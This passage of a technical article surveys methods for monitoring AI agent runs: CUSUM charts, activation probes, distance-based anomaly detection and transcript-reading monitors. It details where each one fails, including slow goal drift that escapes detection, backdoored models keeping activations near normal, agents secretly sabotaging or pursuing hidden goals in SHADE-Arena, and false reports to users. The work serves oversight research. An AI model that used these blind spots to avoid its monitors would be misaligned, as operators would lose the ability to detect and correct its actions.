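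The study covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents used three software frameworks and four models: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were all much weaker than the leading agents of late 2026. Dubey counts 770 runs in which live agents used real tools in the paper's introduction, but describes all 2,823 that way in a later section.

A separate simulator generated step records directly, without a language model, so the signs of each failure were built in. The monitor detected 71% of the simulated failures at a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, with an AUROC of 0.872. Dubey's summary on Hugging Face attributes the same detection rate and AUROC to the 2,823 agent runs. The simulator figures are better read as evidence that the method works when failures look the way its designer expects.

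Dubey compared the monitor with a memoryless baseline, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far one step lies from the average healthy step, allowing for the usual spread of each number and the correlations between them. The comparison used 1,002 runs with injected failures and grouped them by the number of steps that remained after onset:

| Steps after onset | Detection rate of the CUSUM monitor minus that of the memoryless distance |
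|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | +0.09 |
| 4 to 8 | +0.14 |
| 9 or more | +0.40 |

The pattern fits how a CUSUM adds up scores. With *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 12, an alarm within three steps requires an average score of 4.25, which a single-step threshold would also catch. But the 1,002 runs seem to include simulated ones, since a figure caption lists the simulator among the datasets. The simulator has the longest runs, so part of the 0.40 may come from simulated step records. The correlation between the advantage and the number of steps after onset was also modest, at 0.25.

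Runs from outside the project give better support. On the AFTraj-2K collection, the CUSUM monitor detected 51% of failures with nine or more steps after onset, while the memoryless distance detected 17%. Neither detected any failures with three or fewer steps after onset. Only 53 of the 771 failures had nine or more steps after onset, and 61% ended within three, which helps explain the monitor's poor overall detection rate on that collection. A comparison between models also supports this. On the same tasks, the monitor detected 38% of failures in Gemini runs and 57% in Qwen runs, but the Gemini runs had a median of only four steps after onset, while the Qwen runs had eight. Among runs with similar numbers of steps after onset, the monitor detected 53% of failures for Gemini and 56% for Qwen.

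On two datasets of short runs, a memoryless distance based on the change from one step to the next ranked runs better than the CUSUM monitor, with AUROCs of 0.848 against 0.777 on one dataset and 0.665 against 0.556 on the other. Those datasets also had the fewest healthy runs to learn from. An operator whose agents usually fail within a few steps of onset has little reason to use a predictor and a running sum.

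Dubey's CUSUM also behaves differently from the one in the worked example. It sums squared errors, which have no upper limit, so a single very surprising step can push it past its threshold. In the live runs that Dubey plots, injected loops, tool failures and abrupt changes of goal all triggered an alarm one step after onset. Alarms this fast are not evidence that the monitor added up small deviations.

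### Why slow drift escapes

Dubey added the CUSUM partly to catch slow drift, in which every step looks predictable, but it didn't work. Every monitor based on the surprise of single steps missed slow goal drift, and only a measure of a run's self-consistency detected it, weakly. The same monitor caught between 66% and 86% of abrupt goal changes on four of the five datasets that contained them, so the problem is that the change is slow.

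The predictor causes this failure because it predicts each step from the one before, so its predictions drift along with the agent. Suppose a feature of the run moves by 0.01 standard deviations per step for 100 steps. A predictor that expects each step to resemble the last is wrong by only 0.01 on average, far below an allowance of 0.25, so the CUSUM of its errors never builds up. The deviation from the starting point, however, grows with every step. It reaches 0.25 at step 25, and a CUSUM of these deviations reaches 12 at about step 74.

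Squaring the errors makes small deviations even harder to see. If a prediction error shifts by 0.5 standard deviations, its average square rises by 0.25, which is about 0.18 standard deviations of the squared error. Squaring also discards the error's direction, and a consistent direction is often what distinguishes drift from noise.

Adding up scores over many steps therefore can't compensate for scores that are each based on only a few recent steps. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal, through actions that may each be reasonable in their immediate context. A monitor that compares each action only with the previous one evaluates it in that same context, so it can miss the drift.

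### Comparing with a fixed reference

One remedy is to measure each step's distance from a fixed reference, such as the original task, and feed that distance into the CUSUM. The monitor has to accumulate the distance itself rather than a predictor's error, because if the predictor learns to follow the growing distance, its errors can stay small even as the run drifts.

*ContextEcho* (2026) uses a fixed reference to measure changes in the persona of coding agents. It puts the same five questions, each in five wordings, to a model at eight points up to step 1,500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.04 on the drift measure at steps 1 and 5 but 0.68 by step 25, well above the study's cutoff of 0.30. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed below the cutoff throughout. Repeating the questions requires extra model calls, and a change of persona is not the same as a change of goal, but the method doesn't depend on whether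 the change is gradual or sudden.

Accuracy depends heavily on how the reference is worded. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) scores prompts to coding agents by their similarity to short texts that describe good and bad patterns. The choice of texts affected accuracy more than the choice of similarity model, and the largest gain came from replacing abstract maxims with sentences that resembled real tasks. The system scores users' prompts, not the agent's actions, so its accuracy may not carry over to goal drift. But a one-line task description used as the reference could cause a similar problem, because installing a missing library has little in common with "fix the login bug" even when the fix requires it.

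The right reference can also change during a run. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests agents with simulated users who revise their request over several turns, and grades the result against the final version. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the first message would penalise the agent for doing what the user now wants. One solution is to update the reference when the user changes the request, but never because the agent changes its plan.

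Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) show in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that a baseline automatically re-estimated from recent data gradually absorbs a slow shift, so a CUSUM built on it can miss the shift too. A fixed baseline instead flags legitimate change. They conjecture that no monitor can avoid both errors against every adversary.

### What the theory assumes about a run

The figure of 5,700 steps between false alarms depends on conditions that agent runs rarely meet. The textbook setting has one fixed distribution of scores before the change and another after it. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that a deployed model's interactions are dependent, because each prompt may depend on earlier answers, tool results and feedback. Xie suggests looking instead for a change in how each score depends on the past, and allowing the scores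 to keep changing afterwards.

If adjacent steps have a correlation of 0.5, as assumed earlier, the CUSUM in the example raises a false alarm every few hundred steps instead of every 5,700. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) reports that using charts designed for independent data on correlated data has led to seriously misleading conclusions. The usual remedy is to predict each value from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors, which are independent if the model is right.

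This remedy restores independence but also removes much of the evidence of slow drift. With a correlation of 0.5, a lasting shift of 0.5 in the scores becomes a shift of only 0.29 in the standardised errors and takes about three times as long to detect. With a correlation of 0.9, the shift shrinks to 0.11. Dubey's predictor does the same thing in a more elaborate form.

The theory extends to dependent data. The statistician Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that a CUSUM remains close to optimal when false alarms must be very rare, provided that it uses the likelihood of each observation given all earlier ones and that evidence of a change eventually accumulates at a steady positive rate after it occurs. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the general form. But the simple recursion usually fails for dependent data, so the monitor must recompute its sums from many starting points.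 Lai reduced the computation by considering only recent starting points, which reintroduces a window. The method also needs the distributions before and after the change. Tartakovsky and colleagues note that the distribution after the change is rarely known in practice, and for agents the distribution before it is only an estimate from past runs.

Normal conditions also vary between runs and within them. A normal run whose scores are all 0.2 too high (one standard deviation in the earlier example) would trigger a false alarm about every 280 steps, and one whose scores are 0.4 too high would trigger one about every 66. Within a run, an agent may read files, then edit them, then wait for slow tests. A normal test phase of 50 steps that averages 0.5 looks the same as the start of the drift. Separate baselines for different kinds of step would help if the monitor can tell them apart. The operator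 should also check the false-alarm rate on complete normal runs instead of relying on the formula.

Classical analyses assume that a change lasts until the monitor detects it, but an agent may escape from a loop before then, or the run may end. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested change detectors on recorded sequences of tool-use tasks. One detector stopped 31 sequences after an average delay of 2.68 tasks, but 17 others ended before it raised an alarm. Another set of 50 sequences averaged 1.30 violations each without a monitor. The same detector stopped nine of them and prevented an average of 0.22 violations per sequence.

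## Scoring a model's internal activations as it runs

A window or a CUSUM can only add up evidence that is already in the scores. An operator who has the model's weights can compute a score from its activations at every token, instead of one per step.

### From activations to token scores

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token's activation is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

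*s*(*i*) = *w* · *x*(*i*) + *b*,

where *x*(*i*) is the activation of token *i*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A researcher trains the probe on examples of trouble and of normal behaviour, adjusting *w* and *b* until the troubled examples score higher. Labels usually apply to a whole prompt or run, so training also requires a rule for combining token scores. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* avoids this by labelling single tokens. It checks the agent's code after every edit, and each token up to the next edit gets the result as its label.

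Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe adds about 4,000 multiplications per token to the roughly eight billion that the model already performs. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that their probes need about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with similar accuracy. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that copying activations out of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight. Current serving software can add other overhead. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, note that the documented method for extracting activations from vLLM, a widely used server, writes them to shared storage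 and requires operators to turn off the processing of long prompts in chunks.

As Gao points out, a model computes its activations from the text it has read, so an ideal monitor with the same text could do at least as well as a probe. The probe's practical advantage is that the model has already done the compute-intensive work of processing the text.

### Combining thousands of token scores

A run produces tens of thousands of token scores, which the monitor has to reduce to one. These are the main ways to do it for a text of *n* tokens:

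| Summary | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean | [*s*(1) + … + *s*(*n*)] / *n* |
| Maximum | max over *i* of *s*(*i*) |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average | max over *i* of *E*(*i*), where *E*(*i*) = *αs*(*i*) + (1 − *α*)*E*(*i* − 1) and *E*(0) = 0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | max over *i* of [*s*(*i* − *w* + 1) + … + *s*(*i*)] / *w*, for a window of *w* tokens |
| Attention weighting | sum over *h* and *i* of *a*ₕ(*i*) · *v*ₕ(*i*), where *a*ₕ(*i*) = exp *q*ₕ(*i*) / [exp *q*ₕ(1) + … + exp *q*ₕ(*n*)] |
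| MultiMax | sum over *h* of [max over *i* of *v*ₕ(*i*)] |

The last two use several "heads", numbered *h*. Each head uses a token's activation to compute a value *v*, which serves as the token's score, and a relevance *q*, which determines its weight. Attention weighting averages the values with those weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) introduced MultiMax, which takes each head's highest value and ignores the rest. *hacktrace* (2026), which detects coding models that cheat on their tests, also has a summary named MultiMax, but it averages the eight highest token scores, so a single odd token matters less.

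A live monitor can compute all of these from the tokens it has seen so far. For attention weighting, it only needs two running totals for each head, one of the weighted values and one of the weights. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses a cumulative maximum, so the prediction at each token doesn't depend on later tokens.

### Ten suspicious tokens among 10,000

Suppose normal token scores are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A text of 10,000 tokens contains ten consecutive suspicious tokens whose scores average 3. For each summary, the operator sets the threshold so that at most 1% of normal texts of this length exceed it.

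| Summary | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.023 | 2% |
| Maximum | 4.75 | 34% |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average (*α* = 0.5) | 2.7 | over 95% |
| Maximum of rolling means (10 tokens) | 1.5 | nearly 100% |

Ten suspicious tokens with an average score of 3 raise the mean of a 10,000-token text by only 0.003. The means of normal texts vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the mean detects the suspicious tokens little better than chance. The maximum isn't diluted, but it also picks up the most extreme noise, and the highest of 10,000 normal scores is typically about 3.8. Rolling means do best because averaging over ten tokens cuts the noise to about a third and leaves the suspicious stretch at 3.

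Text length also affects these scores. A threshold of 4.26 on the maximum gives false alarms on 1% of normal texts of 1,000 tokens, about 10% of those with 10,000 tokens and almost 100% of those with 900,000, because each extra token is another chance of an extreme score. With attention weighting, a longer text instead dilutes the effect of the suspicious tokens. If each of the ten suspicious tokens gets 100 times the weight of a normal one, together they hold 92% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens but only 9% in a text of 10,000, and their contribution to the score falls from 2.8 to 0.27.

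As with windows of steps, the best summary depends on how long the anomaly lasts. If every token scored 0.05 too high, the mean would rise by five standard deviations, and the other three summaries in the table would barely change. McKenzie and colleagues found this pattern in real conversations when they trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" ones, such as requests for medical advice. The mean and two kinds of weighted average beat the maximum and the rolling means. They suggest this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its text.

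### Long inputs to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested these summaries on much longer texts. They trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyber-attacks. They didn't use the probes to monitor what an agent does.

Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes only on short inputs and also used short inputs to set their thresholds. They made the long test inputs, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by surrounding an ordinary or harmful request with whole code repositories.

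| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention weighting | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention weighting within rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention weighting, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |

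The errors match the worked example. The mean and attention weighting miss the attack among the code, and the summaries that take a maximum raise many more false alarms. According to the paper's text, attention weighting triggers too often on long inputs, but its results show the reverse. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window version for their further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. Training on long inputs worked about as well as training on short ones but cost 22 times as much.

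The chosen probe was weaker on conversations that began innocently and escalated into an attack over several turns, missing 26% of them. The moving average missed only 5% but also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The chosen probe did even worse on disguised requests, missing 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. An operator can send uncertain cases to a language model for a second check, at extra cost.

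Like these long inputs, an agent's run may contain a few decisive tokens among pages of code and tool output. An operator should therefore measure a probe's false-alarm rate on normal runs of realistic length, because results on short prompts give little information about it.

### Distance from normal activations

All of these probes need examples of trouble. A one-class monitor instead measures how far an activation lies from those of normal runs. The standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which Dubey used on step records. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) computes it for activations as

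√[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)],

where *μ* is the average normal activation and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. For 4,096 numbers, the matrix has over eight million distinct entries, far more than a modest sample can determine. The usual remedy, which that paper also uses, is to add a small constant to the diagonal before inverting the matrix.

A simpler version ignores the correlations and divides each number's deviation by its own standard deviation. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to the change in activation from one layer to the next. The clearest anomalies appeared in numbers that hardly vary on normal inputs, where dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies any shift. The method monitors every layer because signs of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set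 off by a trigger in the input, appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3 but in the late layers of Gemma 2.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use the simpler distance on agent runs. They record the final layer's activation at the last token before the agent acts, once per step. With *d* numbers per activation, the score of step *t* is

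*z*(*t*) = √{[sum over *k* of ((*h*ₖ(*t*) − *μ*ₖ)/*σ*ₖ)²] / *d*},

where *h*ₖ(*t*) is the *k*-th number, and *μ*ₖ and *σ*ₖ are its average and standard deviation over the steps of successful runs. The largest *z*(*t*) becomes the score of the run. Scoring a run takes about a millisecond or less.

The main test used 660 runs in which Llama 3.1 8B played a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. Only 64 runs succeeded. Most of the failures were silent. The agent wrote a polite message and either stopped early or handed the customer to a human, without completing the task.

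| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated tool calls and text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text's embedding from successful runs | 0.551 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Its poor result here depended partly on which model simulated the customer. The embedding scored 0.805 in a smaller set of runs where GPT-4o simulated the customer, but 0.547 when an open model did. The activation distance scored 0.781 with GPT-4o and 0.810 with the open model.

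The activation distance's lead over content-blind rules is less certain. After Naagarajan and Streif adjusted for transcript length, its AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. This may be partly because the distance is a maximum over steps, which tends to be higher in longer runs. The number of steps alone scored within 0.07 of the activation distance, and the two confidence intervals overlap. They also removed every run with a tool error, which left 73 failures with no surface sign of trouble. The distance then scored 0.624 (confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720), which is better than guessing but too weak to support an alarm on its own.

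Combining steps by taking the maximum score came first or tied for first on only 3 of 13 datasets. On arithmetic tasks, averaging the three highest step scores often did better, and in one case raised the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.853. Naagarajan and Streif suggest that a wrong calculation disturbs several steps a little, while giving up disturbs one step a lot.

They also compared the distance with a trained probe on 165 runs, and report AUROCs of 0.842 for the distance and 0.793 for the probe. This comparison favours the distance because its reference set included the successful runs being scored. When they held each of those runs out, the distance's AUROC fell to 0.781, about level with the probe's. Labelled failures gave no clear advantage, but with only 21 successful runs the probe had little to learn from. In practice, the distance also tolerates unlabelled failures in its reference set.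 Its AUROC hardly changed when they made up 30% of the set, since most steps of a failed run are normal.

### When unusual processing leaves a trace

Research on mechanistic anomaly detection explains some of this unevenness. The aim is to detect when a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks fine. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose created such cases in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) by training two models to answer correctly when a prompt named someone like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it named someone like "Bob". They then fitted detectors on easy Alice questions and tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob questions in a harder set.

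On arithmetic, the best detectors were close to perfect for both models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for the five arithmetic tasks, but between 0.42 and 0.53 for the other five, which included city populations and the sentiment of reviews. For three of those five, the model had not properly learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. It had learned this for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still performed near chance there.

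Detectors did better when the two groups of activations were farther apart. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the groups' averages by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The choice of distance measure mattered much less. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with results from a detector that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours. An operator therefore gains little by combining several distances computed from the same activations.

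A large distance can also have a trivial cause. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so detectors could succeed based only on the name's absence. Detection became harder on most tasks when the normal and anomalous prompts each used 16 names. In agent runs, a new tool or an unfamiliar file format could similarly raise the distance when nothing is wrong.

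An attacker who controls a model's training can even train it to keep its activations close to normal. Instead of measuring distances, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) estimates how well a set of trusted examples accounts for the model's behaviour on a new input, and flags inputs that they don't explain. The method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several kinds of language-model backdoor, including cases where disguised activations made distance-based methods fail. But it needs more compute than a probe because it uses gradients, which a model doesn't compute in normal operation.

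### Probes on multi-step runs

Few studies have tested trained probes on multi-step agent runs. The main ones date from the second half of 2026 and use open models much smaller than those behind the leading agents. None tests whether probes can detect drift over a hundred steps.

Ruan and colleagues report the most encouraging results. They trained linear probes to predict whether an agent would eventually fail at two simulated tasks, crafting items and shopping online, with a separate probe for each of the first six rounds. In the crafting task, the probe for a 7-billion-parameter agent reached an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. In the shopping task, the AUROC for a smaller agent rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. Stopping the runs that the probes predicted would fail reduced the number of generated tokens by up to 60% and kept about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded.

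These probes may have recognised difficult tasks rather than failing runs. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. Scoring each attempt by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 runs, but can't distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In the crafting experiment, which had 100 tasks with eight attempts at each, at most 1% of the comparisons used to compute the AUROC are between two attempts at the same task.

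Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore compared only attempts by the same model at the same task. Early monitors then scored between 0.50 and 0.55, and probes on the activations of coding agents were similarly weak. Prediction improved later in a run and was better for weaker agents, which may partly explain Ruan's higher figures. Knowing that a task is hard is still useful for saving computation, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular run has gone wrong.

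Ruan and colleagues also found that activations predicted failure better than behaviour did, but their behavioural monitor used only a few measures, such as token counts and error keywords. Gao compared activation probes with a better-informed text monitor, which read everything the agent had seen. Both predicted whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in tool results by the AgentDojo test. At a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms, the text monitor and the main activation probe each detected 2 of 38 bad cases. A second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts but detected none of the 38.

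Probes can also monitor an agent whose weights are private if its transcript is run through an open model. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with runs by Google's Gemini models, training probes on a smaller open model's activations to detect false reports to the user. This gives up the main saving in compute, because the second model has to process the whole transcript. When each run was scored by its highest-scoring token, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 19% of the runs with false reports at a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, and all of them at 5% per turn. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, about 15% of normal runs of that length would have at least one false alarm at the 1% rate, and about 56% would at the 5% rate.

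## Having a language model read a long transcript

Step records and distances between activations can show that a run is unusual, but not whether the agent did what the user asked. A language model can check this, because it can read the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the tools' output together. It returns a verdict or a suspicion score, for example from 1 to 5, and the operator can set a threshold on that score as on any other anomaly score.

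Transcripts often include the agent's written reasoning as well. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports, based on tests at the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, so operators should rely less on visible reasoning than before.

### Four ways to read a run

Suppose a user tells a coding agent at step 12 not to change the billing database, and at step 170 the agent runs an ordinary command that changes it. Neither step looks suspicious alone, so a monitor has to connect the two. Each common reading procedure can fail to do this in a different way.

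| Procedure | What the judge reads | How it can miss the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | All 200 steps at once | The model overlooks one of the steps or doesn't connect them |
| Separate windows | 20 steps at a time | No window contains both steps |
| Layered summaries | A summary of shorter summaries | A summary leaves out the instruction or the name of the database |
| Structured record (a "ledger") | A list of actions, targets and user instructions | The model that writes the record omits one of the facts |

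Windows have the most obvious limit, since no 20-step window can contain both step 12 and step 170, even if the windows overlap. If the monitor repeats the user's instructions at the top of every window, it can catch the change to the database. But it still can't catch a conflict between two of the agent's own actions in different windows, such as a failed test at step 40 and a report at step 180 that all tests passed.

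When the model reads the transcript in windows, a local problem has less unrelated text around it, and each alarm identifies the part of the run that triggered it. The operator usually scores the run by its highest window score, so longer runs, which have more windows, trigger more false alarms, as they do with the highest token score.

TRACE (2026) selects regions of the transcript to inspect instead of using fixed windows. It carries forward the evidence it finds in each region, then judges the run. In the database example, it could connect steps 12 and 170 even though no region contains both. But it has to select step 12 before it has evidence that the step matters, and it could easily pass over an instruction that looks routine.

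Layered summaries cover the whole run. A model summarises each part of the transcript, then summarises the summaries, and a judge reads the result. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues introduced the technique at Anthropic to monitor agents that operate a computer, and described it as early research in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. Its weakness is that each layer discards details before anyone has seen the whole run. If each layer keeps a given detail 80% of the time and the losses are independent, two details that must each pass through two layers will both reach the judge only about 41% of the time.

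In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that layered summaries improved monitoring of harmful computer tasks by up to 13%. They still considered the monitors unreliable, with an average accuracy of 77%. Their agents had a default limit of 15 steps and mostly finished within ten, so the test provides little evidence about how monitors handle details 150 steps apart.

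### What happens as transcripts grow

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) compared whole-transcript reading with a two-stage ledger in *Paranoid Monitors*. They used seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Every run came from one task in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents pursue a hidden harmful goal alongside their assigned work. The assigned task was to read a user's emails, work out what she owed her friends and pay them.

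Yang and colleagues lengthened harmless runs by adding searches of emails and files, then sorted them into six length bands, from under 10,000 tokens to more than 50,000. They then inserted a violation near the beginning, middle or end, and paired each run containing a violation with an otherwise identical benign run. The four types of violation tested whether a monitor could find a detail, work out who a description referred to, combine information from several actions, and apply a restriction set by the user.

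The whole-transcript monitor gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The main measure was the suspicion gap, the average score of bad runs minus the average score of benign ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank as transcripts got longer and was about zero above 50,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues call this "paranoia" because the monitor gave benign runs high scores too, and beyond 30,000 tokens these were sometimes higher than the scores of bad runs. Length wasn't the only problem, because for two of the four violation types the monitor separated bad runs from benign ones poorly at every length.

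In the ledger method, one model call reads the full transcript and extracts the relevant facts, and another call scores only those facts. With Sonnet 4.5, this kept the gap above 1.5 for most violation types in the longest band. All seven models got better at detecting broken restrictions. The weakest model, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations, which seems to conflict with the paper's summary that the method restored calibration in every model.

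The ledger also reduced refusals. When Haiku 4.5 read whole transcripts with one of the violation types, it refused to assess 100% of them in the four shorter bands and 80% and 87% in the two longest. It apparently treated the request to assess wrongdoing as a request to help with it. A neutral instruction to extract facts from a log avoided this. But with the neutral wording, the judge sometimes didn't recognize that the facts described a violation and gave them low scores.

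The comparison gives the ledger several advantages. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each violation type, specifying what to check, but asked the whole-transcript monitor to look for suspicious behaviour in general. They also told the monitor that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious in themselves. A monitor following this instruction could reasonably give a low score to a payment that broke the user's restriction.

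For three of the four violation types, the extraction prompt asked for a pass or fail verdict as well as facts. The judge's instructions then tied a pass to a score of 1 and a fail to a score of 4 or 5, so the size of the gap partly reflects the scoring instructions. A fairer test would give a whole-transcript monitor the same specific question and the same scale.

A gap in average scores also doesn't determine how many bad runs a monitor detects. If every benign run scores 1, half the bad runs score 4 and the other half score 1, the gap is 1.5 but the monitor misses half the bad runs. If every benign run scores 2 and every bad run scores 3, the gap is only 1, but a threshold between 2 and 3 separates them perfectly.

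Finally, the long transcripts were artificial. In the longest transcripts, inserted filler made up more than half of the text for three violation types, but only about 6% for the fourth. A real agent's long transcript contains related work, changes of plan and mistakes, which could make a violation easier or harder to recognise.

Models also differ in how well they handle long transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on generated transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. When the monitors had the information they needed, their average accuracy declined smoothly with length, but no individual monitor's accuracy followed that curve. Two monitors were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-transcript results did not predict the drop. Operators therefore have to test their chosen model on transcripts as long as those their agents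 produce.

### Ledgers written before the rules exist

The tailored prompts in *Paranoid Monitors* work only if the operator knows beforehand what kind of violation to look for. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. A writer model reads each transcript once and records the agent's actions in a ledger, without knowing which rules will apply. Later, a reader model receives the ledger and one rule, but not the transcript, and scores the run from 1 to 10.

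The better of their two formats was a chronological account of about 1,100 tokens that listed each action with its target, amount and outcome. They tested it on 900 runs from three benchmarks. The SHADE-Arena runs had a median length of 27,800 tokens, and the runs from the customer-service benchmarks τ-bench and τ²-bench were much shorter. The same 12-billion-parameter model wrote and read the ledgers, and it also read the whole transcripts for comparison. The table gives the AUROC for some of the tests.

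| What the monitor had to detect | Ledger | Whole transcript |
|---|---|---|
| A single forbidden action, SHADE-Arena | 0.889 | 0.884 |
| Violations that depend on several facts, SHADE-Arena | 0.777 | 0.703 |
| A single forbidden action, τ-bench | 0.938 | 0.830 |
| The same τ-bench rules without tool names | 0.920 | 0.769 |
| Sabotage by agents that operate a computer | 0.770 | 0.896 |

Most of the gain on rules that depend on several facts came from one rule, which forbade emails to anyone the user had not mentioned. To apply it, a monitor has to compare an action late in the run with names in the user's messages. With the ledger, the AUROC on this rule was 0.840, compared with 0.591 for the same model with the whole transcript and 0.630 for a 31-billion-parameter model.

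The larger model did better on other rules that combine distant steps. On τ-bench, where the monitor had to count orders or add up payments, the 31-billion-parameter model read whole transcripts and beat the ledger by 0.080. It also detected covert sabotage best in all three settings that Nagarajan and colleagues tested.

Ledgers seem to help partly because they make the reader focus on actions. When the smaller model had to list the relevant actions before judging a whole transcript, its AUROC on the SHADE-Arena rules that depend on several facts was 0.772, which was not significantly different from the ledger's 0.780 in the same comparison. Appending the full log of tool calls and results to the ledger reduced accuracy on those rules by 0.086, although it gave the reader more information.

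The ledger's clearest advantage is that it saves tokens when several rules are checked one at a time. Checking a SHADE-Arena run against eight rules this way took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 with repeated reading of the transcript. For a single rule, the ledger used slightly more tokens, 34,000 against 30,100. The saving also disappears if the operator knows all the rules and can check them in one call. In a test with ten rules, a single call on the transcript was about as accurate as the ledger and used about as many tokens.

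Later checks can't use a fact that the ledger omits. Nagarajan and colleagues examined 611 SHADE-Arena actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, and found that the ledger entry included that detail for 71% of them. In the computer-use runs, the decisive evidence was often in file contents and command output, which a short record can't hold. Ledgers also did worse on rules about what a message said. On τ²-bench, where users can operate tools too, the ledgers often didn't record whether the user or the agent had acted, which caused false alarms.

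An operator should therefore keep the transcripts after writing the ledgers. For simple rules, a script may be enough. On single forbidden actions in τ-bench, a plain list of tool calls reached an AUROC of 0.963, although it included call details missing from half of the transcripts in the ledger test. The list scored 0.496 on rules that depend on several facts, no better than guessing, because it left out the user's messages.

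### Records that keep the original evidence

A structured record can also organise the evidence without rewriting it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) split a transcript into paragraphs of the agent's responses and tool calls paired with their results. Each piece has its original text, an identifier and its place in the run. A program with no language model then groups the pieces into units of a demand, an action and a response. It sorts these units by part of the task, and labels the latest part as current and the others as history. The monitor reads this arrangement and has to cite the pieces that support its findings.

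The program doesn't paraphrase, so it can't lose the name of a database in a summary. It can still put related evidence in different groups, and the monitor still has a lot to read.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitors were given only what happened before the objection and had to identify the decision that the user should have checked. Seven of eight recent models improved on all three of the test's measures when they read the organised evidence instead of the original transcript. The eighth, GPT-5.6 Terra, improved on one and did slightly worse on two. Most gains were a modest 2 to 10 percentage points, but chance is a less likely explanation because they were consistent across models. Every session contained an objection, so the test doesn't measure how often the monitors would raise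 false alarms in ordinary sessions.

### Checking each step against the authorised task

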